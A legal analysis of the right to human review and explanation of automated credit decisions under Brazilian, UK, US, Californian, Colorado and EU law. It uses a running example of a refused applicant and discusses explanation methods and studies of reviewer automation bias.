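Brazil's 2018 general data protection law (LGPD) gives people the right to request a review of solely automated decisions that affect their interests. Article 20 expressly includes decisions that define a person's credit profile. An applicant can therefore argue more easily than in the EU that the right covers a credit bureau's score, whatever a lender later does with it. A 2011 law on positive credit records had already given registered borrowers the right to ask a lender to review a solely automated decision.

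Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law originally required a natural person to conduct the review. The government removed this requirement by decree in December 2018. In 2019, Congress tried to restore a version of it, under which the data protection authority would have taken account of a company's size and the volume of its processing. President Bolsonaro vetoed the provision, and Congress let the veto stand. His official reasons included the claim that compulsory human review would interfere with credit risk analysis, reduce the supply of credit and affect inflation.

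A Brazilian bank can thus answer a request by running its software again. This can help the applicant only if the data or the model has changed. For example, if the bank first marks the debt as settled, her score rises from 584 to 619 and she gets the loan. Rerunning the model doesn't help an applicant whose data are correct but whose new job is not among the model's inputs, and Article 20 does not guarantee her a person who could decide against the score.

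The LGPD partly makes up for this by giving applicants a right to clear information about the criteria and procedures behind the decision, except for trade secrets. If a company withholds information on that ground, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. Such an audit is unlikely to find an error in one person's record, such as a paid debt still listed as unpaid.

### The same refusal under five laws

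The table covers a case in which a bank's software refused a personal loan to an applicant who scored 584 points. No employee was involved, and the applicant has a receipt for the settled debt. The Colorado entry is for a decision made after 1 January 2027.

| Law | Trigger | Who must review | Grounds for declining a review | Remedy | Result for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | A person | The request is manifestly unfounded or excessive | Complaint to the ICO, or a court claim | An employee has to consider her receipt |
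| US federal law | A refusal, for the reasons; an inaccurate entry, for the dispute | Nobody at the bank; the bureau investigates the entry | The bank owes no review; the bureau may reject a frivolous dispute | Damages for defective reasons or a defective investigation | She has the entry corrected and applies again with 619 points |
| Colorado | The score materially influences an adverse decision | A trained person with authority to override | The review is not commercially reasonable | Enforcement by the attorney general, limited by the court order | She should get a review but cannot enforce it herself |
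| California | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | A person, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Federal financial privacy law covers the data | Enforcement by the state | She probably has no right to an appeal and must use federal law |
| Brazil | Solely automated decision that affects her interests | A person or software | None listed in Article 20 | Complaint to the data protection authority, or a court claim | A new run helps her only if the bank first corrects the debt |

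## What makes a human review meaningful?

Most of the laws described so far require a person to carry out the review, but a person can confirm a refusal in ten seconds without opening the file. Whether the review is meaningful depends on the reviewer's authority to change the result, competence to understand it, available information, available time, and independence. No law lists all five criteria, and some of the clearest wording comes from guidance that does not bind the courts.

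### Where the criteria come from

The GDPR gives people a right to human intervention but does not specify what the reviewer must do. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), often cited as WP251. Under these guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. To be more than "a token gesture", the review must be done by someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

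According to a later passage, when a person demands a review of an automated decision, the reviewer again needs the authority and capability to change it. The reviewer must also thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including any additional information from the person affected.

The Working Party was an advisory body, so its guidelines do not bind courts, which could read Article 22 differently. But its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed the guidelines in 2018, and the national authorities on the Board investigate complaints and can impose fines. A bank that ignores the guidelines therefore risks a fine.

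UK law sets a binding test of whether there was meaningful human involvement in a decision. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but the law does not otherwise define "meaningful". The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance on automated decision-making, proposes five criteria. A person should assess the decision while she can still affect it, be able to influence the outcome, and have the discretion and authority to alter it. She should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and she should take the relevant data into account.

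She should do this for every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks remain automated. Designing the system or entering an applicant's data does not count either. The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). Kennedys advise organisations to watch for secondary legislation that defines meaningful involvement. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply the concept inconsistently.

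California's binding rules set three conditions for human involvement, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the technology's output to make the decision, review and analyse that output together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If any condition is not met, the technology substantially replaces human decision-making and the rules apply.

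An earlier draft of the definition also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) narrowed the definition to simplify compliance and bring it closer to laws elsewhere, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. *FSOR Appendix B*, which contains the agency's replies to public comments, records the objection that minimal human involvement would now exempt a system from the rules. Critics said businesses had already used this strategy to get around New York City's law on hiring software. The agency replied that a business cannot simply certify that the rules do not cover it, because using the technology without real human involvement would still break the law.

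### Symbolic involvement at Uber and Ola

On 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on human involvement in cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It argued that its Risk team in Kraków investigated each case by hand after receiving a signal of possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the ruling, the court found that Uber had not shown this to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a first warning and a temporary block, then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation.

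The drivers were asking for information rather than a new decision. They could claim an explanation of the logic only if the decisions were automated, so Uber's argument about its Risk team mattered. The court ordered Uber to give drivers access to the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the processing was accurate and lawful. The law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber had wrongly rejected the requests of three plaintiffs, but that the evidence was insufficient for a fourth.

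WageIndicator reports that the court in the Ola case also required oversight to be meaningful, not just a token act. The court held that Ola had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests and that the drivers needed enough information to understand or challenge the decisions. The automated processes in the two cases included calculating fraud probability scores, which resemble credit scores because they rate how a person is likely to behave.

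The rulings bind only the parties, but a bank could face the same argument. Suppose it claims that an officer checks every application below 600 points. On the Amsterdam court's reasoning, the claim would be more convincing if the bank could show that the officer had asked applicants for documents and that their answers had sometimes affected the result.

### What the AI Act requires

Annex III of the AI Act classifies AI systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but not those that profile people, as credit scoring does. A lender that uses a simple statistical formula may still argue that the formula isn't an AI system.

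Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
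- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A bank that develops its own credit model has both sets of duties.

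For the systems in Annex III, these duties start on 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, but the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. A model already in use when the duties start is covered only once its design changes significantly. An applicant refused credit before December 2027 therefore has to rely on the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive.

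### Oversight of a system and review of one case

Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the overseer of a credit model must be able to reverse its output in a particular case, including the refusal of the applicant with 584 points. But the Act gives the applicant no right to make her do so. Article 86 can entitle someone to an explanation, but not to a new decision. An overseer may spend her working day comparing approval and default rates without opening any applications.

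Suppose a bank refuses 3,000 applications a month, 30 of them because of false entries in a bureau report. To monitor the model, employees examine a random sample of 60 refusals. Each refused applicant has a 2% chance of being in the sample. The sample has about a 46% chance of including at least one of the 30 wrong refusals, so in more than half of months the employees find none. If they find one and correct it, up to 29 others remain.

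This could still be adequate oversight of the model, since only 1% of the refusals are wrong and the sample is large enough to detect a serious fault. But it does little for an applicant who has a receipt. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) makes a similar distinction, stating that spot checks do not satisfy the right to human intervention because the person affected does not initiate them.

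Individual reviews can, however, improve oversight. The ICO advises organisations to monitor the results, because the system may have a fault if reviewers often change its decisions.

### Authority and competence

The main sources agree on authority, competence and information to a large extent but say little about time. None of them expressly requires independence.

| Source | Legal force | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
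|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 29 Working Party | Guidance | Required | Required | All relevant data | Not mentioned |
| ICO | Draft guidance on a binding test | Required | Training and qualifications | Relevant data and factors | Not mentioned |
| California's rules | Binding, compliance by 1 January 2027 | Required | Ability to interpret and use the output | The output and other relevant information | Implied, according to the CPPA |
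| AI Act | Binding from 2 December 2027 | Required | Competence and training | Ability to interpret the output | At most part of "necessary support" |

A reviewer has authority if she can change the result in the case before her. A job description that mentions a power to override is not enough to show this, because the power may not cover that case. Suppose a bank lets its reviewers approve loans of up to €20,000 for anyone with at least 550 points. A reviewer there has enough authority to grant the applicant with 584 points a loan of €10,000. At another bank, the software blocks every manual approval below 590. Its reviewer could reverse a refusal for someone with 595 points, but for this applicant she can only repeat it. The second bank's review fails unless she can pass the file to a colleague who can approve the loan and will consider it properly.

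Competence means that the reviewer can interpret the output and decide how much weight it deserves. On the figures used earlier, 584 points correspond to a default risk of about 16%. A reviewer who knows this, and knows that the model does not account for job changes, can judge whether a new permanent contract makes up for the low score, so her review meets the competence requirement. An employee on the complaints line may have the same power to approve loans but believe that 584 points mean a 58.4% chance of repayment. Her review does not meet the requirement, because she greatly underestimates the applicant's chance of repayment and may refuse the loan for that reason alone.

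The sources differ on how much a reviewer must understand. California requires reviewers to know how to use the output for the decision, which they can learn without knowing how developers built the model. The ICO's draft also mentions the system's logic, limitations and risks, and the ICO warns that complex profiling makes it hard for reviewers to explain or challenge a result. A bank with a model of several hundred decision trees would have to give its reviewers more training or better tools than one with a short scorecard.

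### Information and time

In a review that passes the information test, the reviewer opens the bureau report, finds the debt listed as open, and compares the creditor and account number with those on the applicant's receipt. In a review that fails, her screen shows only the score, the cut-off and a recommendation to refuse. The receipt is in another department's inbox, so she may read the screen carefully and still miss the one document that matters. If the bank bought the score from a bureau, it may have to obtain the underlying report before anyone can review the case.

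Businesses told the CPPA that nobody could review every piece of "relevant" information, and asked it to require review of only "necessary" information. The agency kept "relevant" but replied that a reviewer does not have to examine "all" information. The EU guidelines use "all", but only for relevant data, so the two standards may differ little in practice. A reviewer checking whether one debt is settled does not need to read three years of card payments, but might need some of them if the applicant claims that the bank has misjudged her income.

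No source sets a minimum time for a review. In the Californian consultation, critics wanted the rules to state that reviewers need sufficient authority, resources and time. The CPPA declined because, in its view, the duty to analyse the output already includes devoting the necessary time and resources. This reply shows how the agency interprets its rules, but it is not part of their text.

The time a reviewer needs depends on the file. Suppose that opening the bureau report and comparing it with the receipt takes six minutes. A reviewer who has to complete 32 files in an eight-hour day averages 15 minutes for each, which is enough. If she is also allowed to set a file aside until the former creditor replies, the review passes even when the evidence conflicts. With 240 files in the same day, she has two minutes for each. Even if she is competent and has full authority, she cannot make the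 comparison in most cases, so the review fails. A quick review can still be meaningful, however. If an applicant typed €300 instead of €3,000 as her monthly income, a reviewer with her payslip can see the error in a minute.

### Independence

The EU guidelines refer only to "someone" with the required authority, so a lender may let its own employees review refusals. None of the sources says that the reviewer should come from a different department or an outside body.

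Independence can still matter, because a reviewer needs real discretion. A bank might cut her bonus whenever a loan she approved against the score ends in default, but never when she refuses a customer who would have repaid. She then risks part of her bonus if she approves the applicant with 584 points. The bank could hardly claim that she has "discretion and authority to alter the decision", as the ICO's draft puts it, so the review should not count as meaningful. It should count if the bank judges approvals and refusals by the same standard.

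The Consumer Credit Directive does not expressly require a second officer, so the officer who refused the application might also receive the complaint, and she may be reluctant to admit a mistake. A second officer is safer, but a small lender may have only one qualified employee. Such a lender could at least require her to respond in writing to each new fact.

Independence from the software is harder to secure, because automation bias can affect reviewers even when nobody is pressuring them. Article 14(4) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of this bias, but awareness does not guarantee that they will resist it.

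### Before the decision or after a complaint

Human review has two roles in UK law, according to *Humans in the Lead* (2026), which the law firm Shoosmiths wrote for London's local authorities. It helps to determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is a duty for organisations. The ICO calls the first role human involvement and the second human intervention. Involvement must take place before the organisation applies the decision to a person, while intervention comes afterwards, at that person's request.

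A later review cannot turn an automated refusal into a human decision. In one of the ICO's examples of a decision without meaningful human involvement, a bank's software decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and an employee looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. Under the EU guidelines, a loan decision is likewise solely automated if an algorithm makes it and the system delivers it "without any prior and meaningful assessment by a human".

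A bank might send automatic refusals immediately and have an officer look through them the next morning. Under the ICO's approach, the officer's check comes too late to count as involvement, and it isn't intervention because no applicant asked for it. The bank could fix this by holding the refusals until the officer has examined them.

Whether an earlier examination can replace a later review depends on the law.

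| Law | If an employee meaningfully examined the case before the decision | If an employee reviews the refusal after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | The right to human intervention does not apply | The bank provides the safeguard, but the refusal still counts as automated |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The applicant can still request a review if software took part in the assessment | The bank fulfils her request |
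| Colorado's Act | The applicant can still ask for a review if the score materially influenced the refusal | The bank meets its duty |
| California's rules | The rules on automated decisions do not apply | The business may not have to offer an opt-out |

Human review before a decision also differs in substance from review after it. Before the decision, an officer who reads the file of the applicant with 584 points sees an open debt and has no reason to doubt it. The applicant can send her receipt only after the refusal, when she learns of the entry. A careful review before the decision can therefore meet every criterion and still produce the wrong result. However, it also protects applicants who would never complain and spares them the delay of a wrong refusal. The EU guidelines recommend making complaints easy by sending a link to an appeals process with the automated decision, along with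 agreed timescales and a named contact.

### Can a second automated run count?

Running the model again is not a human review, even if the bank uses a different model the second time, such as a language model that reads the applicant's letter. The EU guidelines require "someone" to carry out the review, the ICO defines human intervention as having a person look at the decision, and California's appeal requires a human reviewer. Brazil is the exception, because its law does not guarantee review by a person.

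A bank covered by Article 22 of the GDPR would gain little by running the software again. If the software refused the applicant a second time and no person influenced the result, the refusal would be a new solely automated decision, and she could demand human intervention again.

A second run can still be a useful step within a review. Suppose another applicant scored 560 because of a similar false entry. A reviewer corrects it, and the model returns 595 points, five short of the cut-off. If the system then sends a second refusal automatically, nobody has considered the new job that the applicant described in her complaint. If the reviewer weighs the new score against the job and then makes the decision, the run has informed that decision and the review can count as meaningful. When the corrected score is high enough, as with the first applicant's 619 points, the bank can approve the loan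 at once. The applicant then has what she asked for and is unlikely to object that no person took part.

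## What must be explained about the score?

For human review to work, both the applicant and the reviewer need an explanation of the score. The applicant needs it to know what to object to. If the bank tells her only that her score was too low, she doesn't know which document to send. The reviewer needs it to judge whether the objection is a good reason to depart from the output, because the score alone doesn't show whether the document changes the result.

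In the invented case, the bank's scorecard starts at 350 points and adds or subtracts points for four characteristics.

| Item | Points on the stored record | Points on the corrected record |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 350 | 350 |
| Income | +110 | +110 |
| Time in current job | +60 | +60 |
| Account history | +99 | +99 |
| Recorded open default | −35 | 0 |
| Total | 584 | 619 |

The applicant is 16 points short of the cut-off of 600, and the open default, a debt she has already settled, takes 35 points off her score. The reviewer can see from the table that this entry alone caused the refusal. If she had been 50 points short, correcting the entry would not have been enough, and the reviewer would have needed another fact in her favour.

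The applicant may only need to know that the bank counted a particular debt against her. The reviewer needs the full breakdown of the score and a list of relevant facts the model does not use, such as whether a job is permanent. The breakdown cannot show these facts because it covers only what the model uses.

### The refused phone contract

The leading EU ruling on explaining scores is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman referred to as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

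CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The bureau challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this information did not let her understand how the bureau had arrived at the score.

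The ruling became final, but the bureau disclosed nothing more. The Vienna city authorities, responsible for enforcing it, decided that the bureau had already done enough. CK challenged their decision, and the Administrative Court in Vienna had to determine what the bureau had to disclose to her. It appointed an expert, who listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check this information, the bureau would also have to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

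The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. According to the information CK received, her credit standing was very good, but the bureau's actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

### What counts as meaningful information

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the bureau owed CK "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU read this as a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach a result. The right is mainly meant to let her express her view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which she cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

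The Court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The applicant with 584 points would learn little from a formula with several hundred terms, even if it contained everything the bank knew. A company that uses a complicated model must still explain the result, and it must describe the process so that the person can understand which of her data it used.

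The Court also suggested that the Vienna court might accept as enough an explanation of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. For the invented applicant, this could be a single sentence saying that the bank would have approved her loan if she had not had the open debt.

People have a separate right to check whether their data are correct. It comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give them access to the data themselves. An applicant who suspects a mistake should therefore ask for a copy of her data as well as an explanation.

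The Court also addressed the contradiction between CK's good score and her refusal. If the bureau had prepared a different profile for the phone operator, CK was entitled to see it. The bureau also had to explain how it reached the actual result and why that result differed from the one it sent her. A clear description of a calculation that the bureau did not use for the decision would not be enough.

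Article 15(1)(h) guarantees this information only for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. If a loan officer really decided on the application, the applicant can still demand an explanation from the bank under Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive.

### Trade secrets

A bureau may fear that competitors could use its explanations to copy its model. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what a person learns, but they can't justify withholding everything. A company that invokes either must give the information it wants to protect to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU rejected this provision because, as in the SCHUFA judgment,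 it found that a member state cannot fix the result of such balancing in advance.

The law firm Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection (CJEU C-203/22)* notes that the Court gave no definitive answer on where transparency ends and secrecy begins. For a typical loan refusal, the two may conflict less than they seem to. If the bank says that the default lowered the score by 35 points, it reveals part of its scorecard. If it says only that it would have approved the loan without the default, the applicant can object equally well. A competitor could learn from this only that the default lowered the score by at least 16 points, and would need to know the score and the cut-off to work that out.

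The length of the procedure is a bigger obstacle for her. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling of 2019 and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. Few people would spend that long in litigation over a phone contract. A regulator can put pressure on a company sooner, as when Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company over unexplained automated refusals.

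### Does the AI Act add anything?

Article 86 of the AI Act creates another right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer, such as a bank, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, which includes credit scoring. The decision does not have to be solely automated, but it must affect the person legally or in a similarly significant way, and she must consider the effect harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

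However, Article 86(3) limits the right to cases where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already grants an explanation. The argument is persuasive for an ordinary consumer loan, like that of the applicant with 584 points.

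This argument is less persuasive for loans that the Consumer Credit Directive does not cover. Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that another law does not already provide the right, which suggests comparing the laws case by case. Suppose a loan officer refuses a mortgage after giving weight to a model's score. The directive does not apply, and because the officer made the decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR does not guarantee an explanation. A self-employed carpenter who wants a business loan has the same problem because she is not borrowing as a consumer. For both applicants, Article 86 may provide the only general right to have the bank explain the score's role.

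Article 86 of the AI Act may not cover decisions based on a score bought from a credit bureau, because it applies to decisions "taken by the deployer". If the bureau runs the system and the bank only receives a number, the bank could deny being the deployer, and the bureau could deny having made a decision. The CJEU closed a similar gap in the GDPR with the SCHUFA judgment, but the AI Act is worded differently, and a court might not read it the same way.

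The start date is also uncertain. The 2026 amendments postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that they did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. Read literally, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before December 2027, because Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The applicant could respond that Annex III already lists credit scoring. Until a court decides, a bank that answers requests now avoids the risk of a breach.

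### Three ways to explain 584 points

Whichever law applies, a lender has to choose a form of explanation. Three common ones are a list of reasons, a feature attribution and a counterfactual. A list of reasons names the characteristics that lowered the score most, which is similar to what US law requires after a refusal.

To rank the reasons, the lender has to compare the applicant's points with a baseline, which could be either the highest possible points or the average applicant's points. The average for defaults is −5 because one applicant in seven has a recorded default.

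| Characteristic | Her points | Maximum | Difference from maximum | Average | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 110 | 150 | −40 | 100 | +10 |
| Time in current job | 60 | 120 | −60 | 70 | −10 |
| Account history | 99 | 110 | −11 | 90 | +9 |
| Open default | −35 | 0 | −35 | −5 | −30 |

When her score is compared with the maximum, the short time in her job lowers it most, followed by her income. The default, the one false entry, comes third, so a notice with only two reasons would omit it. When her score is compared with the average, the default comes first by a wide margin. Both rankings are calculated correctly, but only the second would prompt her to look for the receipt.

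A feature attribution divides the score among the characteristics. SHAP, a common method, uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing joint winnings among players. It starts from the average score, here 605, and adds the applicant's characteristics one at a time, in every possible order. A characteristic's SHAP value is the average change in the expected score when it is added. If the characteristics are independent of one another, the SHAP values for this scorecard are the differences in the last column. They add up to −21, which is the applicant's score of 584 minus the average of 605.

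The SHAP value of the default is −30, but removing the entry would raise her score by 35 points, because the method compares her with the average applicant, who loses five points for defaults. A reviewer who added 30 points would expect a corrected score of 614 instead of 619. The mistake would not matter here because both scores are above the cut-off.

Correlated characteristics can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the bank also records whether a debt collector has contacted each applicant, and that collectors have contacted exactly those with a recorded default. The scorecard ignores this contact. One version of SHAP fills in the characteristics it has not yet added with values typical of people who share the ones already added. Since the contact and the default always occur together, each gets a value of −15. A reviewer could conclude that removing the default would raise the score to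 only 599, one point below the cut-off, and uphold the refusal.

Another version ignores the correlation when it fills in the missing values. It correctly assigns −30 to the default and zero to the contact, but to do so it must calculate scores for people who do not occur in the data, such as someone with a default whom no collector has contacted. This is harmless with a simple scorecard, but a model of several hundred decision trees may give such people arbitrary scores, because its training data contained no examples of them.

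A counterfactual, like the explanation the CJEU suggested, describes a change that would have reversed the result. If it concerns the default, it is the most useful of the three explanations for this applicant. But several changes could have given her the missing 16 points, and the software may select a different one. For example, it may be true that she would have been approved with an extra €250 a month, but telling her this draws her attention away from the false entry.

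The counterfactual can also be bad advice, because income and time in a job are connected. If she moves to a better-paid job, she might gain 30 points for income but lose 50 for starting again with a new employer, and her score would fall to 564. The counterfactual was correct about the model, since it changed only her income, but she can't easily do that in reality.

All three forms rely on the stored record, so they cannot show that an entry is false. The applicant can recognise the mistake only if the explanation is specific enough. "Negative credit history" could refer to many things, but the creditor's name and the date of the debt would help her find her receipt.

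### Testing the model instead

Even with correct data, an explanation may reveal a fault in the model without showing that the decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues examined this problem for counterfactuals and two other methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME slightly alters an applicant's data in various ways, calculates the model's estimate for each version, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Anchors looks for a combination of characteristics, such as an open default and less than three years in a job, that almost always leads the model to make the same decision about similar people who share them.

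Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. She may reasonably object that a larger loan is harder to repay. If she is right and LIME approximates the model closely enough, the model must be wrong about some combination of data similar to hers. Freiesleben and colleagues show that this does not mean the model is wrong about her. The same limitation applies when an applicant's intuition conflicts with a counterfactual or an anchor. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so a bank could admit the fault and still uphold the refusal.

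Freiesleben and colleagues propose that applicants should be able to test the model with a limited number of alternative inputs. An applicant with a receipt for a debt wrongly listed as unpaid could enter it as settled and see that the bank would approve the loan. The test result and the receipt together would give a reason to reverse the decision, which a surprising LIME result would not. They argue that the GDPR's right to an explanation may already include such access.

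Lenders can object that repeated tests would reveal the model to competitors or help applicants adjust their answers. Limiting the number of tests reduces this risk. The reviewer could instead run the test and report the result, but the applicant would then have to trust the bank to run it properly.

### Should the bank have to justify its decision?

Suppose a breakdown of her score shows an applicant that she lost 20 points because of her postcode. She now knows that the postcode mattered, but not why the bank considers it a fair or lawful reason to refuse her. Górski argues that the lender must explain this too. He calls technical explanations alone a "regulatory fiction", because developers designed the methods for their own purposes and consumers usually can't act on the results.

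Górski borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how she defends it. A judge giving reasons for a judgment sets out the facts, the law and the argument connecting them, not the activity in her brain. If she relied on an expert, she cannot merely write that the expert decided the case. He thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to present the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions and a chain of reasoning. He finds support in Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, which requires the bank to explain the significance and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic.

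He also cites studies in which lawyers did not know how to interpret the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. This evidence is only indirect, because the lawyers looked at passages of text that software had marked as relevant to a classification, not at a short notice about a loan. The studies show that raw technical output can confuse educated people, but not that an applicant would fail to understand a plain sentence about an unpaid debt.

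Part of what Górski demands already follows from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which he does not discuss. He mentions earlier rulings from Amsterdam and Austria under which companies had to disclose only the general weights of factors across all cases. Those weights would hardly be enough now, because the explanation must show which of the person's own data the company used. But the CJEU did not require companies to defend their choice of factors. A bank can argue that the laws require only an explanation, and that an applicant who considers a factor unlawful must rely on the rules against discrimination or the misuse of data.

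A justification can also be convincing but wrong. "People with unpaid debts default more often, and you have an unpaid debt" is a reasonable argument, but it fails if the applicant has no unpaid debt. If a bank may defend a decision without regard to how it was made, it could give a respectable reason for a refusal that had a different cause. The CJEU guards against this by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". Górski himself suggests that language models could draft justifications from the case data and the output of explanation tools, but warns that they can invent facts. He would support the models with logical rules based on expert knowledge. A justification therefore needs to be based on an accurate technical explanation.

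Another objection is that written justifications take too much staff time. A bank that refuses 3,000 applications a month and spends ten minutes justifying each refusal in writing needs 500 hours a month. If only 5% of the refused applicants ask for a review, justifying just those decisions takes 25 hours. The bank could therefore send every refused applicant a short counterfactual and write a full justification only after a review. For the applicant with the receipt, the first message would identify the disputed debt. If the reviewer still refused the loan, she would have to explain why the receipt did not change the result.

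## Do human reviewers correct the model's mistakes?

A reviewer with the authority, time and information to change a refusal can still uphold a wrong one or reverse a correct one. In studies of lending, people have improved on a credit model mainly when they had information about the borrower that the model lacked, and have usually done worse than the model alone when they had only its data. None of the studies described here tested the situation covered by the Consumer Credit Directive, in which a refused consumer sends new evidence and asks the lender to reconsider, so their findings apply to it only indirectly.

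Reviewers can rely on a system too much, which is called automation bias, or too little. Psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits in the 1990s distinguished errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong output, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system raises no alarm. A reviewer who has the receipt for the settled debt and still confirms the refusal at 584 points makes an error of commission. If she never opens the bureau report because her screen shows no warning, she makes an error of omission.

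Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject a system's advice even when following it would lead to better decisions. A reviewer who approves loans on a hunch despite poor scores may be an example.

### Reviewers who see only the model's data

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on oversight in lending from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources, chose between applicants.

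The borrowers were 528 members of the public who had played a trust game. Each received a loan of 100 points, invested it for a return of 300, and decided how much to send back. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would repay the most. A "generic" model used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out the last two. Each banker then saw 12 pairs of borrowers and chose one from each pair, either alone or with advice from one of the models. Each banker earned the amount that one of their chosen borrowers had repaid.

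| Advice | Average repaid by the borrowers bankers chose | Average repaid by the borrowers the model recommended |
|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 points | – |
| Fair model | 107.2 points | 114.9 points |
| Generic model | 109.8 points | 119.8 points |

The bankers did about as well as chance, and advice didn't help them. Even when a model's advice strongly favored one applicant, the professionals followed it only about 55% of the time. In a conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The models' advantage may be overstated, however, because the researchers trained and tested them on the same 528 people.

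The professionals still followed some of the advice, including the discriminatory part. The generic model favoured men and Germans, and it shifted choices towards them in both professions. The effect was clearer for nationality than for gender. Without advice, the bankers had shown no preference by gender or nationality, so a bank cannot assume that unbiased staff will stay unbiased when using a biased system.

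The researchers had warned participants that the generic model took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Afterwards, participants rated the two models as equally fair. The biased advice influenced participants despite the warning, so the awareness of automation bias that the AI Act is meant to ensure may not be enough. Participants' accounts of their own behaviour were also unreliable, as those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it than the others.

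The experiment resembles routine oversight more than a review after a complaint. The professionals saw the same characteristics the model used and could not ask a borrower for a document, so they could improve on the model only by weighing the same facts better.

Ben Green and Yiling Chen found similar limits among laypeople. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would default or whether defendants released before trial would fail to appear or be arrested again. Participants who saw a model's estimate predicted more accurately than those who did not. But participants could not tell how accurate the model or their own predictions were, and they did not rely on the model more when it performed better. In a related experiment on pretrial release, *Disparate Interactions* (2019), people who saw the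 model's estimates predicted less accurately than the model alone. The estimates also led them to raise their predictions of risk for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

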